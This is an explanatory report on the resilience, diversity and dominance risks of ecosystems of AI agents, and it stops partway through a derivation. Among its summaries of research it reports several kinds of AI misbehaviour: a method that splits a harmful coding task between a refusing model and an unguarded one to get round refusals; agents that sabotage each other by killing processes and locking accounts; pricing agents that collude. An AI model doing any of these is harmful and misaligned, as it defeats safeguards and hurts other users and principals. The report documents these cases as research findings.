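# Resilience, pluralism and resistance to domination in ecosystems of AI agents, and how to assess them

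## What an ecosystem of AI agents is, and what is asked of it

An ecosystem of AI agents is a population of AI systems that act for different people or organisations, called their principals, and interact through shared markets, platforms or infrastructure. It has no single designer. An agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as searching, paying, sending messages or running code. Developers mostly test their agents one at a time, but a population of agents can go wrong in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

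On a second-hand marketplace, for example, a woman tells her agent to find a bicycle for under £200. A few hundred sellers have agents too, which run on models from several companies, and each seller has asked for the best price. The buyer's agent reads listings, haggles and pays. The prices depend on the marketplace's rules, how the AI companies trained their models, and the users' instructions, and nobody chose how this population of agents behaves as a whole.

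A team of agents with one owner differs from an ecosystem because its agents serve one goal and the owner can change or remove any of them. A software firm might run one agent that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it, and if the reviewer causes trouble, the firm rewrites it or switches it off. In the marketplace, a buyer cannot rewrite a seller's agent. Most deployments today are still single-owner teams, and ecosystems of many principals are only beginning to appear, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals. These ecosystems may well emerge without planning. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes this as the default path, with the agent economy open to the human one because closing the borders between them would take coordination among many parties.

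Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, set a stricter test, with four conditions that a population must meet before it counts as a society:

- Individualised objectives. Each agent can pursue its own goal even when that goal clashes with the others or with the system. The goals may be identical, so traders who all maximise profit qualify. The coding team does not.
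- Rules and governance. The agents share rules about permitted actions, visible information and disputes. Agents that meet across the open internet through improvised channels fail here.
- Autonomy. The agents do the deciding. Trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's strategy make up, at most, a society of firms.
- Scale and complexity. The population is large and its members keep affecting one another over time. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot with billions of users fails as well if its copies never influence each other.

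Lee and colleagues do not call the list exhaustive, and they think no existing system meets all four conditions. "Ecosystem" is a looser term than "society". The agents on the open internet belong to an ecosystem because they share infrastructure and can harm each other, whether or not they have common rules. Meeting the four conditions makes a population a society, but not necessarily a good one. A price-fixing ring could meet them, and so could a population whose platform operator reads every message and expels members at will.

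### Why safety does not add up

Most work on AI safety aims at alignment, in which one agent acts on the values and preferences of one principal. When principals want incompatible things, their aligned agents will pursue incompatible things, faster than the principals would themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if everybody's assistant does it, other people cannot find a table while half the tables stand empty.

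A group can lack a property that all its members have. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US practice, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. An examiner who tested either model against its own country's rule would have had no reason to fail it. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in two. The models are old and the experimenters built the clash in deliberately, so the figure can't be used to predict failure rates on real roads.

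A group of agents can likewise fail to remember even when every member can record and look things up. In the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents work side by side, the agents write onboarding guides and lessons-learned documents, and they have a tool to search the group's history. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a first-person account in the voice of one such agent, reports that the agents rarely go back to these records and keep rediscovering the same lessons.

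Conversely, a group can have a property that none of its members has. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond and colleagues also describe a more worrying experiment by Jones and colleagues, who combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that had lost its safeguards. An attacker sends the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to the first and the plainly harmful parts to the second. Single models asked to produce vulnerable code succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. In that experiment a human attacker divided up the work, but group properties can also emerge without bad intent. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had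 none.

Abilities can add up harmlessly too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes four agents producing a financial report that none of them could write alone. One coordinates the work, a second does the research, a third extracts the figures and a fourth does the analysis. It is much less clear whether groups of agents can also acquire *goals* of their own. Hammond and colleagues called the idea speculative in early 2025, and it is the only risk factor in their survey for which they had no case study.

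### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in systems of AI agents first by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable, and then by how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together when agents share a goal and cooperation is welcome. The two driving models failed in this way. In the marketplace, the buyer's and seller's agents might both aim to complete a sale but fail because each waits for the other to confirm first.

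Where cooperation is welcome and the goals overlap only in part, the failure is conflict. The word covers far more than fighting here. It means any outcome that leaves a gain on the table, in the sense that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Overuse of a common resource is the standard case. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource alive in only 54% of cases. (Agents with wholly opposed goals drop out of the scheme, since one can gain only what another loses.)

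Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as when sellers' agents all settle on £250 for a £180 bicycle. Agents can collude without meeting secretly or being instructed to by their principals, because a pricing program can learn by trial and error that undercutting is unprofitable. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. Margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. The researchers inferred collusion from these margins, and Hammond and colleagues consider the inference strong.

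Of the three failures, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make them worse. The driving result is therefore the most likely to become outdated. The classification also leaves out harm from incompetence and from attacks by outsiders, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately as risk factors.

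### Four properties and where they come from

An ecosystem of agents should at least avoid these failures. There is no standard list of the other properties it should have, but resilience, pluralism, responsiveness and resistance to domination cover much of what researchers ask for. All four ideas are older than AI agents, and their histories affect what it would mean to measure them.

Resilience is the capacity of an ecosystem to keep or regain its functions after a failure, an attack or a change in conditions. The idea comes from ecology. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes resilience from stability, which ecologists had conflated. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is how much change a system can absorb while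 the relationships within it persist. In the spruce and fir forest of eastern Canada, for example, an insect called the budworm is very rare between outbreaks. When a run of dry years coincides with mature fir, the insects multiply and destroy much of the fir. This lets spruce and birch grow, which fir would otherwise crowd out. The insects then run out of food and their population collapses, and young fir grows back. The populations fluctuate widely, and these fluctuations allow all the species to persist. In the Great Lakes fisheries, by contrast, catches stayed high for years, then dropped suddenly, and the fish did not recover when fishing eased.

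By Holling's distinction, a marketplace with smooth prices may be stable but fragile. Timing its recovery from small shocks does not show whether a large shock would push it permanently into another state. Recent definitions of resilience combine the two ideas. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, adopts the wording "withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events". One metric it lists, multi-step task resilience, is the percentage of an agent's multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from its own early errors. This is useful for assessing a single agent, but a population in which every agent scores 100% can still collapse. Resilience can also be undesirable. Holling observed that crop pests are extremely hard to wipe out, and the same could be true of a cartel.

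Pluralism is the presence of agents that differ in behaviour, origin and the interests they serve, enough for the differences to affect outcomes. The idea comes partly from ethics and political theory. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* separates the moral view that there are many different values from the political question of how far governments may restrict people in acting on theirs. If there are many values, a population of agents that all trade privacy against price at the same rate makes a choice that was up to the users. A second argument concerns knowledge. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) compares groups of agents to the institution of science. It says that in a single hierarchy a cautious "manager" agent might suppress a wild hypothesis before it could develop, while separate groups leave room for it. The moral argument calls for agents that serve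 different values, and the argument from knowledge calls for agents that think differently and make different mistakes. A population could easily have one kind of variety without the other. The 2026 paper adds that diversity is not enough if the agents work together badly.

Responsiveness is how far outcomes follow what the affected people want, and how far those people can correct them. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which a government should act on what citizens want and citizens should be able to replace it when it does not. The closest concept in the literature on agents is the "faithful representative" in *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). This representative is more like a lawyer than a member of parliament because it owes its loyalty to one client. In an example from ARIA, a delivery vehicle's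 agent pays a pollution fee to residents' agents before the vehicle enters their street. This gives a say to residents who have agents, but not to a child who walks to school along the street and breathes the same fumes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives everyone affected by an agent's actions a role in detecting failures and deciding what counts as safe.

One party dominates others when it can interfere with them at will, whether or not it does. The concept comes from the republican tradition in political thought. Pettit (1997) contrasts that tradition's idea of freedom, the absence of domination, with two better-known ones: negative liberty, roughly the absence of interference, and positive liberty, roughly mastery over oneself. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) gives the example of someone whose welfare depends on other people's decisions and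 who has no recourse against them, whether legal, physical or through friends. By this standard, a marketplace operator that can expel any seller's agent at will, with no appeal, dominates the sellers even if it has never expelled one.

### What three research programmes ask for

The three programmes closest to this subject start from different concerns. ARIA divides the problem into alignment, intelligence and coordination, leaves the first two to industry, and wants infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. It hopes to make progress even with agents that are stupid or misaligned. Tomašev and colleagues fear that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, could first arise as a "patchwork" of less capable agents without anyone noticing immediately. They want layers of defence around a controlled market. Schmidt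 Sciences cites both documents and the survey by Hammond and colleagues as its inspiration. It calls for research that is still missing, starting with testbeds, followed by a theory of agent networks, stronger infrastructure and methods of oversight.

None of them works from the four properties, but each asks for something under every heading or close to it.

| | ARIA | Tomašev and colleagues | Schmidt Sciences |
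|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Tools that hold up against adversaries | Automatic halts and monitoring of systemic risk | Ways to evaluate cascades and hostile sub-populations |
| Pluralism | An explicit aim: many agents, each with its own objectives | An expectation: cheap specialist agents will multiply | A variable to study: how the mix of agents changes outcomes |
| Responsiveness | Agents that follow their users' preferences and report back | Human overseers with power to intervene; legal liability | Displays that make agent populations legible to overseers; dispute resolution |
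| Resistance to domination | No single platform that controls identity, rules and fees | Taxes on excessive accumulation of computing power | Tests for groups of agents that accumulate resources and influence |

Responsiveness is the thinnest row. Its entries mostly concern users and overseers, and people who are neither get little attention.

The sharpest difference is over whether an ecosystem should have a centre. In their DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues want a central, tamper-proof directory that ties every agent to a verified legal owner, and a mechanism that can pause all non-essential activity. ARIA warns against single points of control that can see everything. The positions partly overlap, since the DeepMind paper also lists the capture of infrastructure among its concerns and calls for a balance between central and decentralised oversight. But a mechanism that can stop a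 failure from spreading through the whole population also gives whoever controls it power over every agent and the people those agents act for.

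## Resilience to failures that spread between agents

A central halt is one drastic defence against failures that spread. How much an ecosystem needs it depends on how failures pass between agents and how well the agents recover without it.

Suppose a courier firm changes the format of its tracking messages. A large bicycle seller's agent misreads the new format and records undelivered bicycles as delivered. This shock spreads when other agents act on the false records. A payment agent releases the buyers' money, a ratings agent raises the seller's score, and more buyers' agents choose that seller. The marketplace loses its function when buyers' agents stop buying because so many people have paid for bicycles that never came. Somebody then has to find the cause. Recovery consists of refunds, corrected records and a return of trade. If the marketplace also starts to require proof of delivery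 before payment, it has adapted, and the same shock will do less harm next time.

Only the seller's agent made a mistake, and the others acted sensibly on what it recorded. An error can also become more convincing as it passes between agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents tend to reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently, so agreement among five agents may be no better evidence than one agent's answer. Their guide is for organisations that control all of their own agents. Errors are harder to detect in an ecosystem. As *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out, a supervisor may see only the final output when the mistake happened earlier, in a delegated subtask or an outside service, and another company may hold the logs. The European Union's systemic risk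 board (ESRB, 2025) ranks difficulty of monitoring first among the features of AI that could worsen a financial crisis, above dependence on a few suppliers and the similarity of models.

### The resilience curve

Engineers describe a disturbance by plotting a system's performance before, during and after it. Bruneau and colleagues proposed the basic version in 2003, and measured the loss as the area of the "resilience triangle" between normal performance and the actual curve, as *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) recounts. To turn the curve into a score, let $Q(t)$ be performance at time $t$ as a share of normal performance, and $T$ the length of the period observed:

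$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the system did not work at all during the period.

Two marketplaces can get the same score over the 20 hours after a shock even if only one of them recovers. In the first, performance drops at once to 0.6 of its normal level and climbs back in a straight line over 10 hours. The lost area is a triangle, ½ × 0.4 × 10 = 2 hours of normal performance, so the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. In the second, performance drops to 0.9 and stays there. The lost area is a rectangle, 0.1 × 20 = 2 hours, so the score is again 0.90.

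The first marketplace's fault lasted a morning, while the second's is permanent. Over 40 hours their scores would be 0.95 and 0.90, so whether they look equally resilient depends on the period chosen. A payment service that needs 70% of normal capacity to work at all would be down for the first two and a half hours in the first marketplace and never in the second. The score also doesn't show who bears the loss. A performance of 0.9 could mean that every purchase takes a little longer, or that one buyer in ten cannot buy anything.

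It is therefore better to report several features of the curve. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the usual measures into magnitude (such as the depth of the drop), duration, area, and rate of decline or recovery. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, includes a definition of resilience as the probability that the loss stays below an acceptable maximum and that full recovery comes within an acceptable time. If the maximum loss is 0.3 and the maximum recovery time is 12 hours, the first marketplace loses too much and the second recovers too slowly.

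The assessor also has to choose what $Q$ measures. If it measured completed payments in the courier example, it would look normal for days after the bicycles had stopped arriving. Each curve also describes only one event, and a marketplace that recovers quickly from a power cut might never recover from a large number of forged reviews. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that curves from many different disturbances reveal more about a system's general capacity to cope.

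### The contagion threshold

In the simplest model of spread, borrowed from the study of epidemics, whether a fault spreads widely depends on the number of contacts a faulty agent has, multiplied by the chance that it passes the fault to each. With eight contacts and a chance of 0.2, each faulty agent infects 1.6 others on average. Those infect 2.56 more, which infect about 4.1, and the fault keeps spreading until it runs short of healthy agents. If better checking halves the chance to 0.1, each faulty agent infects only 0.8 others on average, and the fault dies out.

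A failure that dies out can still do some damage first. When the product is 0.8, one faulty agent leads on average to five faulty agents in all, including the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). The general formula for this total is 1/(1 − product), so the damage rises steeply as the product approaches 1. Quick detection lowers the product, as careful checking does. If the operator stops each faulty agent after it has dealt with half of its contacts, the product also falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

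Real agents differ in how many contacts they have. In a population of 10,000, for example, nine in ten agents might have four contacts each and one in ten, known as hubs, might have 44, perhaps because they handle payments or ratings. The average is still eight, but 55% of all connections lead to hubs, so a fault that travels along connections soon reaches them. If the connections are otherwise random, the next agent in the chain has 26 contacts on average (the average squared number of contacts, 208, divided by the average number, 8). Even at the halved chance of 0.1, the product is 2.6, so the fault spreads. Excluding the contact from which each agent caught the fault lowers the three products to 1.4, 0.7 and 2.5, but each stays on the same side of 1.

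Hubs are also the best agents to defend. If all of them become immune, an ordinary agent has on average 1.8 contacts left that could catch the fault, and the product falls to 0.36 even at the original chance of 0.2. Making the same number of agents immune at random would reduce the product only from 5.2 to about 4.7.

The model assumes that each contact carries a fixed, independent risk. This assumption would not hold if agents believed a false report only after hearing it from several others, or if a shared cause made agents fail together without infecting each other.

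### Teams with a faulty member

Connections between agents can spread an error, but they also give other agents a chance to catch it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing teams, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. Teams that pass work down a chain lost 23.7 points out of 100, teams whose members discuss as equals lost 10.5, and teams in which a higher-level agent weighs the others' work lost 5.5. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for these hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but the three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both kinds of fault.

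This evidence for hierarchy is weaker than it looks. Two of the six teams, one chain and one team of equals, did only programming, the most fragile of the four tasks. Performance fell by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. The experimenters also left the agents at the top of the hierarchies intact. When they corrupted agents that hand out work in two of the other teams, performance fell further than when they corrupted the agents doing the work, and a hierarchy shares this weakness because it also depends on a central agent.

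Corrections worked well when Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that checked all messages. In one three-agent programming team, a member made faulty by rewritten instructions had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Both measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When messages were corrupted instead, the same team recovered about 93%. The agents remained easy to fool in other ways. In one example, all six teams accepted faulty code after the experimenters added a comment saying that the bug had been fixed.

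A few teams did better when their messages contained errors. An obvious mistake led the other agents to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent then fixed older mistakes too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones will probably catch more errors. The larger obstacle to applying these results to ecosystems is that nobody in a marketplace has the right by default to appoint an inspector and let it read every message, as a team's owner can.

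### Groups that share a resource

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that have separate interests. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its joint welfare, and to transform in response to them. Their agents pick apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster on a fuller tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears, so every agent gains when the others show restraint.

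The score is based on four curves: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the agents eat, and how hungry they are. For each one, the experimenters compare the area under the curve with and without a disturbance, separately for the decline and the recovery. They then combine the four results with a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57, so well-fed agents do less to offset dead trees. A group also scores higher if it copes better with a later shock than with an earlier one.

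Which agents did better depended on the disturbance. When apples suddenly vanished, agents trained by trial and error in the orchard generally did better than agents that ran on GPT-4. When two greedy bots arrived and then left, the GPT-4 agents did better, and in some runs they changed their harvesting after the bots had gone, while the trained agents harvested as before. In several cases a harsher disturbance produced a better score, which the experimenters attributed partly to the reward for improvement. Chance could also be a reason, since each condition had only five runs.

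A group that ruins the orchard in calm conditions has little left to lose, so it can look resilient when compared with its own undisturbed behaviour. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) therefore used one common baseline to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. Each group faced a permanently greedy bot and one to three sudden losses of apples. People scored consistently higher, and talking to each other made little difference to their scores. The GPT-4 agents' resilience fell sharply as the shocks got worse when they could not exchange messages, but when they could, it held up until the shocks were both frequent and severe. People tended to leave the last apples on a tree, while the agents tended to eat them. In a follow-up four times as long, with slower regrowth, people kept the orchard going. The experimenters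 did not run the agents in that version because they had already exhausted the orchard in the shorter one.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap between people and agents may have closed since. The method will stay useful for longer than the result, provided it keeps the common baseline.

### A queue that nobody could use

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), agents based on much newer models managed queues of computing jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

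Each agent faced the same situation and reached the same solution, which would have worked well for a single agent. No fault spread from one agent to another, so the contagion threshold doesn't apply. (Why agents behave so alike is a question about pluralism.) Making each agent more persistent, an obvious way to improve its own resilience, would only lengthen the queue. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice, and adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model's tendency to collaborate. The company gives figures for just one run, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

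Agents can sometimes end a breakdown on their own. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They began to sabotage each other by killing processes and locking accounts. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, 98% ended in a truce, and in many of the successful episodes the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A truce may be easier between copies of one model than between agents from competing companies.

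### Can a system gain from stress?

The strongest form of adaptation is antifragility, in which a system ends up better off because it was disturbed. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) looked for an early sign of antifragility. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team 50 questions about the risks facing banks, then ten harder versions of each question, with contradictions, excess detail, ambiguous terms or outdated figures. Answer quality fell by 32% to 35% in all five set-ups.

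The researchers then tested whether the answers could at least be useful for learning. They fitted a model that predicts the quality scores from the amount of stress in the question, then used it in reverse to estimate the stress from each answer's scores. If the estimates vary more than the actual amounts, the researchers take this as a sign that the system responds to different stresses in distinct ways, which a later learning process could use. The spread of the actual amounts was 0.186. The spread of the estimates ranged from 0.264 to 0.284, so all five set-ups passed.

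Passing the test may not mean much. The single agent had a slightly larger gap than the team that debated (0.079 against 0.078), and the team with the largest gap lost the most quality. Noise in the quality scores could also widen the inferred spread. As de la Chica and colleagues acknowledge, no system in the experiment learned anything from the stress. The programming teams that improved after an obvious error come closer to a real gain, though only within a single task.

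Learning from shocks can also make a population more fragile. The European Central Bank simulated investors deciding whether to keep their money in a fund or withdraw it. Withdrawing brings a small but certain return, while staying risks getting nothing if the fund defaults. Algorithms that learned by trial and error lowered their estimate of the value of staying after each default they experienced, until they all rushed to withdraw and ended up worse off. Language models did not learn from past payoffs, so they avoided this rush to withdraw, but they were hard to predict because they formed different beliefs about what would happen.

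### When AI agents manage people's savings

Withdrawals from a fund mainly hurt its investors, but simultaneous sales on a stock market reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of people who have no agent. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses 33 years of returns on 20 large American shares to simulate a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings.

Each agent reads the news, decides which shares to favour, checks the client's risk and trades. Half the agents sell when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more often after a big market move, which sets off more trades. When prices fall, volatility rises and many agents sell on the same day. Their sales push prices down further and raise volatility again, so more agents sell. Each client has good reason to want such a rule,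 but the rules cause harm when many agents follow them at once.

In a simplified version of the model, an initial price fall $\Delta p_0$ grows to

$$\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\pi\,\varepsilon\,\lambda\,\alpha}{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agents' share of the market, $\pi$ is the part of their wealth managed under an automatic selling rule, $\varepsilon$ is how much they sell under that rule for a given fall in price, and $\lambda/D$ is how far a given sale moves the price. The loop gain $\kappa$ works like the product in the contagion model. When $\kappa$ is 0.5, a fall of 2% causes sales that lower the price by another 1%, then 0.5%, and so on to a total of 4%. At 0.8 the final fall is five times the first, and at 1 it has no limit.

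The full model never gets near that point. Kohli assumes, in line with research on trading, that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which dampens the loop. Even in a harsher version without this effect, in which every agent follows a selling rule, the loop gain reaches only 0.06. Most of the damage therefore comes from the size of the simultaneous sales, and little from sales triggering further sales. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading pushes the index down by at least 1.41% if they manage 5% of the market, and by at least 2.16% if they manage 15%. The effect is 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers with the same views that review each client once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changes (19.7% a year with agents managing 15% of the market, against 19.5% without any), so a regulator who watched only volatility would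 miss the danger Holling warned about in stable but fragile systems.

#### Why the number of AI providers matters only sometimes

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Kohli's model gives the same result for the agents' opinions. In that model, when one provider accounts for about 80% of use, as among consumer chatbots in September 2026, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors.

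Yet replacing that market with ten equal providers did not reduce market-wide selling, because the simulated agents keep close to a fixed allocation for each client and mostly use their opinions to move money from one share to another. Similar opinions therefore push some shares up and others down. The market falls as a whole only when agents cut their holdings together, which the selling rules make them do. Real agents would behave differently if they all advised their clients to leave the market.

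One provider's failure does less damage when agents are spread across many providers. Kohli fed false bad news to a single simulated provider for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Having ten providers did not protect against false news that reached all of them, which caused a fall of 1.2% to 1.3% in both markets. Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding, in which many clients buy the same few shares. The simulations support this only modestly. A more even spread of providers reduced crowding by about 5% when agents acted strongly on their opinions and made no clear difference otherwise, while making advice more personal reduced it by 10% to 15%.

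#### Remedies and their price

The remedies that worked changed when and how the agents sell. In the table below, "selling" means the fall that agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods, and the last column gives clients' risk-adjusted yearly return. The ranges are 95% intervals from Kohli.

| Remedy | Change in selling | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
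| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Strong random noise in agents' opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different selling thresholds for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' trading when it surges | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, varied thresholds and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

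Random noise makes the agents less alike, but it also makes them trade constantly, and clients pay for the trades. On its own, the cap took effect on 15% of days, but on only 0.7% once the other two measures were in place. Further tests under 14 different assumptions put the reduction from the combination at between 59% and 70% but did not confirm the gain for clients, so it is safer to say that the combination costs clients nothing than that it earns them money.

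The best remedy also depends on the selling rule. Varied thresholds cut selling by 65% when every agent reacted to volatility, but made no clear difference when every agent reacted to losses. In that case, slower trading worked better, cutting selling by 34%.

When Kohli replayed the crash of early 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall from peak to trough was 8.6 percentage points deeper than without them. The combined remedies reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and the market's lowest point was no lower than without them. The simulated agents in all these results follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. The model also leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

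### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, when US share prices were already falling, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

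As in Kohli's model, traders followed rules that made sense for each of them but reacted to the effects of each other's trades. But here the feedback came through trading volume and took minutes. Kohli's model moves in steps of one day, so it could not produce a crash that began and largely reversed within an hour. The episode also complicates the advice to spread sales out. The fund's program was supposed to do that, but it finished in about 20 minutes because it set its pace by volume. An earlier sale of the same size, which also took account of price and time, had lasted more than five hours. Kohli's agents avoid this problem by spreading their trades over a fixed number of days.

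The five-second pause helped only the market in which it happened. While the futures recovered, many firms that normally stand ready to buy individual shares had withdrawn, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those moments earlier.

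## Pluralism and the problem of agents that behave alike

The traders in the Flash Crash reacted to one another's trades, but agents can also fail together without any contact, as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded the job queue. This risk is highest in a monoculture, where many agents rely on the same model, data or supplier. Buying agents from different companies reduces the risk less than one might expect.

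People use "diversity" to mean variety in agents' suppliers, in their behaviour, or in the interests they serve. Suppose that 100 buyers' agents on the bicycle marketplace run on models from ten companies. If all ten models accept any listing with good photographs as genuine, a fraudster can fool every buyer with the same trick. The agents might also fail to serve different interests, since all ten companies might train their models to favour sellers who pay a commission. Copies of a single model would serve more varied interests if each faithfully served its own buyer. Most of the research concerns diversity of behaviour.

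### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excluded other questions because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, chose the same wrong answer 99.87%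 of the time.

Part of the effect of accuracy may come from the questions, because those that good models still get wrong are more likely to contain a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If real tasks contain the same traps, the reason makes little difference to someone who relies on several agents to check each other.

Agents that judge alike can also all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Not all of this is due to shared mistakes, because all the employers had the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can help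 applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

To see how much a change of supplier can achieve, suppose that two agents each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. In general, for error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $r$ between the errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

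A correlation of 0.36 raises the figure to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found these average correlations, the first for pairs from the same model family and the second for pairs from different families. It tested 15 models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Measured shared errors fell less than in the example when families were mixed, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a different method of reading the verdicts, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

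By the same formula, if each agent's error rate fell from 20% to 15% and the correlation stayed the same, shared errors would fall from 9.8% to 6.8%. A buyer who wants a second agent to check the first should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

### The effective number of independent agents

For larger groups, researchers often express the overlap as an effective number: how many independent agents would give an average as reliable as that of the actual group. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains the derivation. Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is wrong about a question and 0 if it is right. Every agent is wrong with probability $p$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $r$. Each $X_i$ then has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ agents has variance

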